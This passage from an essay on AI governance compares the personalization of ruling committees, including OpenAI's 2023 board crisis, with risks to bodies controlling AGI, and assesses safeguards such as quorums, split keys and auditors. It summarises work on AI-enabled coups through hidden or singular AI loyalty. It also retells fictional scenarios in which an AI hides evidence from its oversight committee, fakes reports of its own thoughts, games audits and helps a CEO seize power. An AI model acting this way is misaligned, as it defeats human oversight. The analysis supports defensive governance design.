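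Even a direct count of reversals would depend on which measure of personalism was used. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares six measures and reports that they differ substantially in how often countries move between personalist rule and autocracies where institutions restrain the leader.

### A separate index for democracies

Most of the questions asked about dictators would reveal little about elected leaders, who rarely have officers shot or create private armies. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) instead focuses on leaders' power over their own parties in democracies from 1991 to 2020.

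Eight of the ten items in their index describe a leader's career before taking office:

- whether the leader created the party
- how long the leader had belonged to an established party
- whether the leader had held a post inside the party
- whether the leader had held national elected office for it
- whether the leader had held national appointed office for it
- whether the leader had held local elected office for it
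- whether the leader had held local appointed office for it
- whether the leader had ever held office as an independent

The other two items are expert ratings of how far the party serves the will of one person and how far the government presents the leader as having extraordinary qualities. Creating a party raises a score the most, and long experience in an established party lowers it the most.

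In Venezuela, Carlos Andrés Pérez and Ramón José Velásquez, both from an old party, score −1.34 and −1.02. Rafael Caldera, who founded a party for the 1993 election, scores 1.30, and Hugo Chávez scores 2.55. Chávez later dismantled Venezuela's democracy, but Caldera left office at the end of his term. A high score therefore indicates a risk to democracy but does not reliably predict that a leader will dismantle it.

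The paper concentrates on leaders' earlier careers to avoid confusing causes with symptoms. If researchers counted a president's attacks on the press as evidence of both personalism and democratic decline, they would find that the two go together, but only because they had counted the same behavior twice. Using earlier careers avoids this because what a leader did before the election cannot be a result of what he did afterwards.

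This solution makes the index poorly suited to studying reversal, because only the two expert ratings can change while a leader is in office. Frantz and colleagues find that the score rose by about 1.2 percent with each additional year among leaders who had founded their own party. It did not rise on average among other leaders, though individual scores could still have risen or fallen. Countries also leave the dataset when they stop being democracies, as Venezuela did in 2005, so the most extreme cases are dropped just as they become most serious.

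Frantz and colleagues find that personalism in democracies has increased in recent years. Societies also became more polarized after personalist leaders took office, even accounting for earlier polarization. Personalist leaders came from more populist parties, but these parties did not become more populist once in government.

A common cause could still explain the link with polarization. Venezuelan voters had lost faith in the two traditional parties by 1993, which may have made them more willing both to elect founders of new parties and to see their opponents as enemies. The authors state the causal claim more strongly in the subtitle of their later book, *How Personalist Parties Destroy Democracy from Within* (given in full in Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat*, 2026).

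### Studying the process

Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) introduce a special issue of the journal *Democratization* that covers democracies and dictatorships together. They argue that fixed regime labels hide important changes in how leaders use power, and that researchers should study the separate mechanisms that weaken checks and collective decision-making. They also want more attention to the effects on policy and accountability, which can appear long before anyone would call a country personalist.

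In 2025, Richter and colleagues proposed defining personalization by a chief executive's observable acts to gain authority or escape oversight. These acts can occur when a government makes policy or carries it out. A researcher could therefore record a decree that bypasses parliament without judging how powerful the president is overall.

This approach would have caught Boumédiène's refusal to convene his council in 1967. It is less suited to finding reversals because it records the leader's acts. Researchers would also need to record what other people did to regain power, such as a court restoring oversight or colleagues taking back control of appointments.

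### How far to trust the scores

The most important events in a dictatorship often happen in private, so even a country expert would struggle to say whether a leader was slightly more powerful this year than last. When nothing visible happens, coders tend to leave the score unchanged.

Visible acts can also mislead, because a secure leader may not need to purge anyone, while a frightened one purges constantly. Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for 25 years after independence in 1965, has the lowest possible score on the index, 0. He did govern through a strong party, but in 1988 he also warned that he would rise from his grave if he felt something was going wrong, and he created an advisory post for himself before stepping down as prime minister. The index seems to miss authority that came from prestige and experience.

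Coders know which leaders became tyrants, and this hindsight may also affect how they read leaders' early moves. Dates can be arbitrary too. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda date Mao's personal control of the military to 1964, when he changed China's defense strategy, although he had headed the party's military commission since before the communists took power.

The Varieties of Democracy project, which supplied one of the ratings in the democracy index, typically has about five experts judge each country and year independently, then uses a statistical model to allow for their disagreements. This reduces the effect of one careless or unusually strict expert, but it cannot correct a mistake they all make because they know how events turned out.

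The measures also agree poorly with one another. Blattman and colleagues found correlations between 0.12 and 0.46 among their six measures of personalism, where 1 would be perfect agreement. By comparison, measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all correlated at about 0.7 to 0.9. All six measures broadly agree in classifying Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist, but they differ on Mao's China and on Iran under both the shah and the ayatollahs. Blattman and colleagues had reduced each measure to a yes or no, which discards detail and may have made the disagreement look worse.

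The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. Using an index by Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Sumner, Blattman and colleagues estimate that moving from restrained to personalist autocracy lowers income per person by about 1 percent in the first year. They find no significant difference when they use the yearly index by Geddes, Wright and Frantz.

Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Blattman and colleagues count a regime as personalist if power belongs to one ruler or to a "small elite". That may make sense for explaining economic growth, since a few people can plunder a country as thoroughly as one ruler can. But this definition could put a five-member committee in the same category as a dictator who has just abolished it. The Geddes, Wright and Frantz index measures what the leader himself controls, so it is a better guide to whether collective leadership has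 collapsed, but its scores end in 2010, two years before Xi came to power.

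## Which of these mechanisms could hollow out a body that controls AGI

Political scientists can score dictators because hundreds have ruled, but there is no comparable record for committees that control AGI. The nearest real case is at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, where the board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and he returned within days.

### OpenAI's board and its staff, November 2023

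OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in 2026 that he and his co-founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and after it took on investors in 2019, the nonprofit's board still governed everything it did. Most of the directors were independent and owned no shares.

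On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, the chairman, also lost his seat and then left the company. The four directors had enough votes, but they did not control the company's money or staff.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Within a day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing a new company for Altman's team, according to Luciano-Adams's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). On 20 November, Nadella announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman. He later acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring them and others to Microsoft, according to Atkins's *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (2026).

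By the end of that day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and took Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They also had money at stake. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, points out that employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and that the sale was very unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

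Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. He testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. The other three still had a majority of the remaining board, but they gave in on 21 November. One of them, Helen Toner, testified that Microsoft's offer had made the employees' threat much more credible. Three of the four resigned, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

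Microsoft had no vote on who joined OpenAI's new board, but Nadella acknowledged vetoing some candidates and approving others. GeekWire published texts from a conversation that included Altman, in which Microsoft's technology chief answered one name with a "strong, strong no". Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. Microsoft also pushed for an observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

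The participants disagree about why the board acted. Toner described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, then the technology chief, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026). He also spoke of misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Nadella suspected jealousy or poor communication.

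The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review Altman's firing. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, but the board that hired them existed because of Altman's return. According to OpenAI's summary, they found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but hastily and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

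Elon Musk, another co-founder, alleged in a lawsuit that Microsoft had helped engineer a "coup" and seize the board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without deciding whether they were true.

On any of these accounts, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. The closest precedent is June 1957, when Khrushchev lost his majority in the Presidium but won in the larger Central Committee. However, the Central Committee had a formal right to choose the leader, while OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave. Altman's return also did not establish one-person rule. In May 2026 he was one of eight directors of the nonprofit, and the others could presumably dismiss him again, though the reversal of his first dismissal might deter them.

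### When a leader no longer needs willing people

The employees' letter worked because OpenAI could not run without them. In *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence would end once AI systems outperform top human experts at tasks useful for seizing power, such as strategic planning, hacking and weapons design. They identify three risk factors.

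One mechanism is an AI workforce with singular loyalty, which obeys one person or a small group above law and institutions. Such loyalty could arise openly. For example, a company might train the AI systems that replace its engineers to follow any legal instruction, which would let managers order harmful but legal changes to the next model. An army might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority.

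Another mechanism is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. A senior executive at an AI company would have the best opportunity to create this loyalty, because each generation of AI increasingly helps to build the next. If the executive made one generation loyal to them, it could pass that loyalty on to later generations until a compromised system reached the government or the army.

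The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful systems. Rising costs may leave few companies at the frontier, and AI that speeds up AI research may put one of them far ahead. Within that company, the chief executive or a senior official could demand unrestricted use of the strongest system before anyone else gets it. A mild version of exclusive access occurred in 2026, when Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, to its own staff and selected outside organizations. A single company decided who could use the model, although this was far from one person having sole access.

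In the historical cases, leaders depended on people who could refuse to carry out orders. Lepidus's soldiers deserted him, and one Soviet marshal apparently refused to help arrest Beria. A leader whose AI workforce is loyal to him alone does not have to worry about such refusals. If he also has exclusive access to the best systems, he can prepare without recruiting people who might inform on him. If the AI's loyalty to him is hidden, his colleagues may not know there is anything to resist. He could later replace his human supporters with AI too, so they would have little leverage over him.

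Someone trying to seize sole power would not need to automate a whole army. *AI-enabled coups* points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

This argument assumes that developers can make AI loyal to a particular person. They could instead train it to refuse illegal orders. If that worked reliably, automation might strengthen the old check. Singular loyalty still seems the most likely of the three dangers, because a president or chief executive has a legitimate claim to obedience and can ask for it in public.

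### Two fictional committees

The scenario AI 2027 and a follow-up by the same forecasters both depict a committee that votes on AI without controlling it. They are fiction, so they can illustrate this mechanism but are not evidence that it is likely.

In AI 2027, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that the newest AI at a company called OpenBrain may be working against its developers. The White House amends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes.

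After the vote to continue, the AI builds a successor that is better at office politics than any human. The successor works out what evidence would make the committee stop it and makes sure that none appears. It also supplies a tool that falsely reports that its thoughts are harmless. The members keep their votes and none of them takes over, but the whole committee loses control to the system it supervises. In 2030, AI kills almost everyone.

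After the vote to slow down, the committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, among them the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that says how the AI should behave. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest. Before the 2028 election, the committee agrees to give both major parties equal access, partly because a member who objected could go public. But the president has several allies on the committee and his opponents have few, and voters learn little about how the committee works.

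AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* changes one assumption, so that the AI has the goals its developers give it. OpenBrain's chief executive fears the government will push him aside. He has an unmonitored version of the AI that never refuses a request. In August 2027, using a spy investigation as cover, he persuades a few submissive employees to give him the remaining permissions he needs. His AI then trains the next one to secretly serve him.

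The president creates an oversight committee soon afterwards and takes away the chief executive's special access, but it is too late. The committee votes on company decisions, while the AI talks the committee's more ambitious members out of seizing power for themselves. Rival executives demand an audit, and the AI recognizes the tests and passes them.

The forecasters' guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent, assuming AI itself does not take over. For someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50 percent, the overall range is 1 to 10 percent. The forecasters think the chance is higher if seizures of power by small groups are also counted.

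The scenario depends on one company having a commanding lead and a leader who wants power. It also assumes that developers can choose an AI's goals even though nobody can reliably check them, and AI Futures Project admits these two assumptions are in tension. A chief executive in this position could not be sure the AI was loyal to him. If it was only using him, the takeover would look the same from outside until the AI turned on him. The risk of such a betrayal might deter some plotters.

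### The seven mechanisms in an AGI project

If the committee's members are human, appointing loyalists would work much as it did in earlier committees. A president who could fill two of five seats would gain the same advantage as a party leader. The closest case is Khrushchev's promotion of regional secretaries from 1953 to 1956, because he built his support below the ruling body. The counterparts in an AGI project are the people who run security, test the models and grant access, like the submissive employees in the chief-executive scenario. The analogy weakens if AI does these jobs, because Khrushchev's appointees deserted him in 1964 out of fear for their careers, and an AI loyal only to one person would have no career to protect.

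The effect of emptying seats could depend heavily on what the body has to approve. Barras disabled the French Directory in 1799 by resigning and leaving it without a quorum. If software requires four of five keys to start an AI system and two members leave, the other three cannot start it, whatever the written rules say about majorities. The result is deadlock, and nobody gains control. But if the system is already running and four members must agree to stop it, the same two vacancies let its operator carry on. Jović hoped for a similar effect when he resigned from Yugoslavia's presidency in March 1991 to give the army room to act. The historical analogy therefore holds mainly for a body that has to intervene to stop something.

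In 1933, Terra needed little more than police and firemen to close Uruguay's council. A head of government on a body that controls AGI would be in a similar position, as the only member who commands soldiers. Those soldiers could occupy the data centers where the AGI runs. Occupation would not supply the missing keys, but the soldiers could also threaten the people who hold them. Company executives have no such force, though *AI-enabled coups* describes how they might acquire it by hacking autonomous weapons or having robots secretly manufacture new ones. Both methods require many capable machines, so the danger of a member using force comes mainly from governments.

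Control of information is probably the most serious threat. Stalin's colleagues still had their own ministries and experts after the main discussions moved to his office, but members of an AGI body would rely on reports about what the system can do, whether it is safe and who has used it. AI might write many of those reports. If all the members also took advice from the same AI, whoever controlled it could influence every vote. Khrushchev was in a similar position in 1964, when the KGB ran his secure telephones while its chairman plotted against him. An AI with a hidden loyalty could be even more dangerous, because it could also sabotage decisions the members had made freely.

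An AGI project would offer many grounds for claiming emergency powers, as half of Yugoslavia's presidency did in October 1991. In AI 2027, the argument against slowing down is that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A member of the controlling body might make the same argument, or claim that an attack on the data center leaves no time to consult the others, and either claim could be true. The Swiss president can take urgent measures but must get them approved afterward. That check would be much weaker if an AI had already launched a cyberattack or trained its successor.

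Altman's return shows that a leader who loses a vote can already win with support from outside the boardroom, much as Khrushchev did in 1957. As AI takes over their work, employees will have less influence, whether they support the chief executive or the board. Appeals to the public might become more effective. Bonaparte's government had to invent many of its votes in 1800, but in the chief-executive scenario, AI wins him real popularity by writing his speeches and promoting favorable stories. It is uncertain how far AI could do this, so the comparison with Bonaparte is weaker than the one with Khrushchev.

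Succession control would apply to both people and machines. According to Altman, OpenAI's founders once asked Musk what would happen if he controlled the company and died, and he replied that control should perhaps pass to his children. Altman said this while defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, but Bonaparte did choose hereditary succession in 1804. Any body with one dominant member would face the question of who succeeds that member.

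Whoever controls the training of the next AI model, the machine successor, may decide whose orders it follows, and therefore whether the committee's votes have any effect. None of the historical cases has a good equivalent, though they show that a leader's death can restore shared rule, as Stalin's did in 1953. *AI-enabled coups* warns that leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future, in which case their deaths might change little.

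### Where the comparison breaks down

The consul Bibulus's veto failed in 59 BC because it depended on other people respecting it. A technical lock could make a member's consent necessary whatever a crowd did, because the system would not start without the required keys. No earlier body had this protection. But a lock fails if someone steals an unprotected copy of the AI or if an administrator can rewrite the lock. It also cannot help members who approve a request because they have false information.

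Events could also move much faster. Xi had led the party for more than five years when the legislature removed the presidential term limit. In the fictional case, the chief executive needs about two months to secure the AI's loyalty, and the real dispute at OpenAI took four days. A plotter moving that quickly could not wait to fill ordinary vacancies with loyalists, which is some protection. But colleagues would also have less time to share what they had noticed, and in Svolik's model they can restrain a leader only if they act before he is too strong.

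In a democracy, a body that controls AGI would face courts, legislators and voters, which the Politburo never had to. A judge could cancel an unlawful appointment, and voters could replace the officials on the body. Such checks are good defenses against slow erosion but may come too late in a fast takeover. For example, the trial that revealed much of what is known about OpenAI's crisis ended two and a half years after Altman's return, and the jury decided only that Musk had missed a deadline.

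The choice of cases also exaggerates the danger, because historians write more about committees that collapsed than about those that survived. Suppose 80 out of 100 committees let a leader appoint his friends, and 8 of those 80 collapse. The 20 that don't let him all survive. Someone who studied only the 8 collapses would find loyalist appointments in every one, although 72 of the 80 committees that allowed them survived. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data on dictators show that real leaders often stop early too.

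## Design features meant to keep control of AGI shared

By December 2026 no government or company appears to have put AGI under a multi-key body. In July the AI Futures Project was still arguing for a slower approach to superintelligence, with power spread across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look*. Several published proposals go further and suggest who would vote, on what and by what majority, but they give much less detail on how members would lose their seats and who would replace them.

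### A board for a US government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make a single, US government-run AGI project safer. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid training larger models and using them inside the project. The board would vote at set checkpoints, such as before training starts, before anyone uses the new model for research and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that it is safe to go ahead. Passing a checkpoint would take a supermajority, while a simple majority could settle lower-risk decisions that are easy to reverse.

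The president could halt training alone. Any member of the technical staff could too, but a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing members in much the same way as the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If the AGI board also had five members and needed four votes, the president's party could not approve anything alone. But the chapter on the board does not specify its size, the exact supermajority, the length of terms, or what happens when a member leaves or the president wants to remove one. Hastings-Woodhouse says the wider danger of concentrated power is outside the scope of the work.

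### Gladstone AI and the nuclear chain of command

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, recommends mechanisms like those of the nuclear chain of command to ensure that no person or small group can use superintelligence unchecked.

US nuclear launch procedure is a poor model for shared control of AGI because the president alone can order a launch. The defense secretary and the generals can advise against it, but none of them can veto it. Two-person rules apply to the crews who carry out the order, and are meant to prevent a launch that the president has not authorized. An AGI project built the same way could have many key-holders and still have only one person making the decision.

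Harris and Harris point out that base commanders or similar officers can launch in some circumstances, so the chain of command does not always begin with the president. This increases the number of people who can launch without the president, but the president still needs nobody's consent. They conclude that a project should decide in advance which urgent decisions a few people may make on the spot and which must go to someone with more democratic accountability.

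Their chapter on the chain of command does not settle how many people should approve a major decision or how to remove a leader who seems compromised. It is more specific about access to information. Overseers would talk directly to the researchers instead of relying on the project's leaders. No team member could question the AI alone once it had become persuasive enough to be dangerous.

### Forethought's international project

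Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note, proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes depend on shares in the project. The United States gets 52 percent and the other eight founders get 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent is reserved for countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and later members can buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies may also buy non-voting shares.

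The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. But major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or what rules it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers.

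Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that voting shares should be fixed, because if votes followed population, a country could take over by rapidly creating digital citizens. The arrangement would also be temporary, since people may be able to design a better one with AGI's help. A draft treaty attached to the proposal requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but has no rule for a missed deadline. Rome's triumvirs stayed in office when their term ran out, and the American government would have a similar reason to let the temporary arrangement continue past its deadline.

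The draft treaty is weaker than the proposal in other ways. It omits the founders' separate consent, the kill switches and the plan to divide the encrypted model among the founders. It still requires two-thirds of the votes, but the same two-thirds could amend the treaty. Neither text covers how a government appoints or replaces its representative, so a new American president would presumably take over the 52 percent on the first day in office.

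### Where the designs are silent

*AI-enabled coups* recommends avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If there is one, several senior people should have to approve its most dangerous decisions, and legislators, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee it. The paper suggests in a footnote that the legislature could approve appointments to the top posts and removals from them.

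| Proposal | Appointment | Removal | Empty seats | Who can stop the system alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | President and Senate | Not covered | Not covered | The president or any technician, at first |
| Gladstone AI's chapter on the chain of command | Not covered | Raised as a question | Not covered | Not specified |
| Forethought's project | Presumably each government | Not covered | Not covered | Apparently any founding government |
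| *AI-enabled coups*, for a single project | Perhaps with the legislature's approval | Perhaps with the legislature's approval | Not covered | Not specified |

No design for keeping control of AGI shared includes rules for filling empty seats, although the French Directory fell partly because resignations left it without a quorum. Almost none include rules for removing members, and the law on removal in the United States has just changed.

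### Removal only for cause

A rule that members can be removed only for misconduct or neglect is meant to stop a leader from purging critics. Many American commissions had such a rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five members with seven-year terms, and a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

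Slaughter sued and lost. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC commissioners' protection from removal violates the separation of powers, because the constitution gives all executive power to the president. The Court overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now legally precarious. On the same day, the court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the bank's distinct history. A new AGI board could hardly claim a comparable history, so if it had binding authority over a government project, the president could probably fire its members at will.

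A 1926 Supreme Court ruling is an obstacle to requiring legislative approval for removals. The Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss a postmaster. Congress can still require quorums, supermajorities and Senate consent to appointments. The Congressional Research Service mentions all three as options, but warns that a commission with such rules might act slowly or not at all.

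An international body would be less exposed to this problem. The president could replace the American representative, but not the British or Japanese one.

### Commissions without a quorum, 2025–2026

*Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) lists fifteen US commissions that had no quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025. The immediate cause was a dismissal in eight cases, a resignation or retirement in three and the end of a term in three. The fifteenth commission had never had any members.

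In several cases the loss of a quorum helped the person who caused it. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs. It lost its quorum in March 2025 after one of its three members retired and Trump fired another, while his administration was dismissing thousands of employees. When the board also lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022, a federal court ruled that employees still had to go through the board before they could sue, even though the board could not decide their cases.

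Two federal elections agencies were also left with too few members to function normally. The Federal Election Commission needs four members to do most of its work, and it was at a standstill with two, according to NPR's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members*. NOTUS's *Trump Purges Election Assistance Commission* reports firings in July 2026 at the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections. That commission needs three approvals to act, and it lost its quorum for the third time since 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners*.

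The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model, lost its quorum without any dismissal. According to the board's *DNFSB Announces Loss of a Quorum and Leadership Transition* (2025), this happened because its chair retired on 31 January 2025. By late October it had only one of its five members left, Shetty reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025). Congress had made this more likely by restricting members from staying on after their terms ended, a change that GAO, the government's audit office, describes in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. A president who wanted to weaken an AGI board might only have to wait and nominate nobody.

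A commission can recover after a president fires its members. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum when Trump fired a member, but it was operating again by April 2026, according to Butler Snow's *The NLRB in April 2026* (2026). But the president nominates the new members, so the commission may be friendlier to him than it was before.

### Seven seats and five consents

The effect of emptying seats depends on how the rules define a quorum. Bednar and Phillips, in *Quorum Rules in the Face of Presidential Removal*, distinguish a quorum based on all the seats from one based only on the members in office. Congress has clearly chosen a quorum based on members in office for only four of the 76 commissions they studied. Commissions left to write their own rules choose it more often, because it lets them keep working when seats are empty.

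Suppose a body that controls AGI has seven members, and five must approve a use of the system. Its leader controls three votes, his own and those of two members who depend on him. The other four members are independent. He then removes the independent members one at a time and leaves their seats empty. The table compares a threshold fixed at five votes with one set at five-sevenths of the members in office, rounded up.

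| Members in office | Consents needed, fixed rule | Consents needed, members in office | Votes the leader controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5, so no approval is possible | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, so no approval is possible | 3 | 3 |

Under the fixed rule, the leader never gets permission. If five members are left, he needs all their votes, and if only four are left, the body cannot approve anything. Under the other rule, he can approve whatever he likes once three independents are gone. A separate quorum of four, the usual majority of seven, would not stop him, because he and his dependents could meet with the last independent and outvote that member.

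American agencies have already operated under looser quorum rules. After Trump removed all but one member of the board of the National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, the agency interpreted its law to allow a quorum of one. The Consumer Product Safety Commission kept working with two of its five members because its law allows this for six months.

Forethought's voting shares have the same weakness. If the two-thirds threshold refers to all shares, the nine founders together barely meet it, with 67 percent. If it refers only to shares that carry votes, the United States could make any major decision and amend the treaty alone. Before anyone else joins, the founders' 67 points are the only votes, and the United States has 52 of them, or 78 percent. Even if the 10 percent reserved for cooperating countries also carried votes, the American share would be 52 out of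 77, still just over two-thirds. The proposal separately requires six founders to agree, which would prevent the United States from acting alone, so leaving that requirement out of the draft treaty is a serious mistake.

A fixed threshold still fails when members must agree to stop a running system, because each empty seat makes the required votes harder to reach, which helps the system's operator. One solution is to let permissions expire. If each permission lasted thirty days and needed five new consents to renew, emptying the body would shut the system down. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints don't quite provide this protection, because a model that had passed one could continue in its approved use without another vote.

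### Appointments, terms and successors

Dividing appointments among separate bodies helps prevent packing. If a president, a legislature and several foreign governments each fill some of the seats, no one can appoint a majority. Yugoslavia's presidency had eight separate appointers, but Milošević gained four votes by taking over the governments that chose them. The safeguard is strongest when no appointer has power over another. The founding members in Forethought's proposal are in a better position than Yugoslavia's provinces were, though several depend on the United States for their defense.

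Limits on party membership are weaker than they seem because they restrict whom a president can appoint but do not require that anyone from the other party serve. Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counts 16 Democrats whom Trump fired from 11 bodies that had partisan balance rules but no protection against dismissal. The firings left nearly 40 percent of such bodies without any Democrats.

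Staggered terms slow down packing. If seven members serve seven-year terms and one term ends each year, a president who fills only those vacancies appoints four members in a four-year term, one short of the five needed. A president who can also dismiss members does not have to wait, so staggering offers much less protection in the United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Staggering would also do little against a takeover that took only a few months.

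Each member could have a deputy, confirmed in advance by the same appointer, who takes over at once, so a leader would gain nothing by leaving the seat empty. US law already lets acting officials temporarily run most agencies that have a single head, but Bednar and Phillips note that this rarely applies to commissions. The deputies would have to be as independent as the members, because a leader who chose them would have a reason to create vacancies. A simpler alternative is to let members stay until their successors arrive, which would have kept the nuclear safety board at two members instead of one.

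Bednar and Phillips also argue that a president should not be able to dismiss a commissioner if doing so would leave the commission without a quorum, because the constitution requires presidents to see that the laws are carried out. Even if courts accepted this argument, a president could still remove two members from a seven-member body with a quorum of five. All five remaining members would then have to agree before the body could approve anything.

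### Guards and auditors

In 1964 the KGB supplied Khrushchev's guards while its chairman was plotting against him. The people who guard the data centers and the keys should therefore not all answer to one member. Partly for this reason, Forethought would place half of the computing power outside the United States. Such independence is much harder to arrange in a purely national project, because the president commands the armed forces.

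Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the data centers would have no outside network connection, for security, so even the president could not switch them off remotely. The plan's weak point is that every order to halt training would go through one designated person inside the project. The post could rotate among senior staff, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, so that the model could not manipulate them. But whoever drew up the rota could pick people who would hesitate to carry out the order. It would be safer to have several people in the post at once, each able to halt training independently.

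Independent auditors are a defense against a leader or an AI that controls what the members know. *AI-enabled coups* recommends giving outside auditors access to a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code used to train it. The report cites an experiment in which teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. This is encouraging, but finding a planted objective in a small experiment is easier than auditing a company that is well ahead of its auditors.

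Auditors also need protection from dismissal. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests having a special inspector general investigate the project from within the government, but Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

### Keys split among holders

Forethought proposes encrypting the model and dividing it among the nine founding members, "if technically feasible", so that unlocking it would take at least six of them.

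In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key among several people. Suppose the key is the number 4 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws the line *y* = 3*x* + 4 and gives each person one of the points (1, 7), (2, 10) and (3, 13). Any two points determine the line, and the key is where it crosses the vertical axis. Someone with only one point can't work out the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere.

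To require five holders out of seven, the scheme replaces the line with a curve with powers up to *x*⁴, which takes five points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that four points leave every possible key equally likely. The holders can also generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has a complete copy.

A split key works like a fixed threshold that can't be changed by legal reinterpretation. A president who dismisses a key-holder does not gain that person's share. But if three of the seven shares are lost, the key can't be recovered. The project would therefore be tempted to keep a backup, and anyone who controlled the backup could use the key without the members.

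The more serious limitation is that splitting the key protects the model only while it is stored. A computer has to decrypt the model to use it, and the people who operate the computer might then copy it. To keep control, the members would need chips that run the model only with five valid digital signatures and never release an unprotected copy. A government that had seized the building could probably defeat these protections before long. Soldiers could also disable a kill switch by cutting its cable, so a better design would stop the system whenever it no longer received regular signals from the members.

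### AI that refuses unlawful orders

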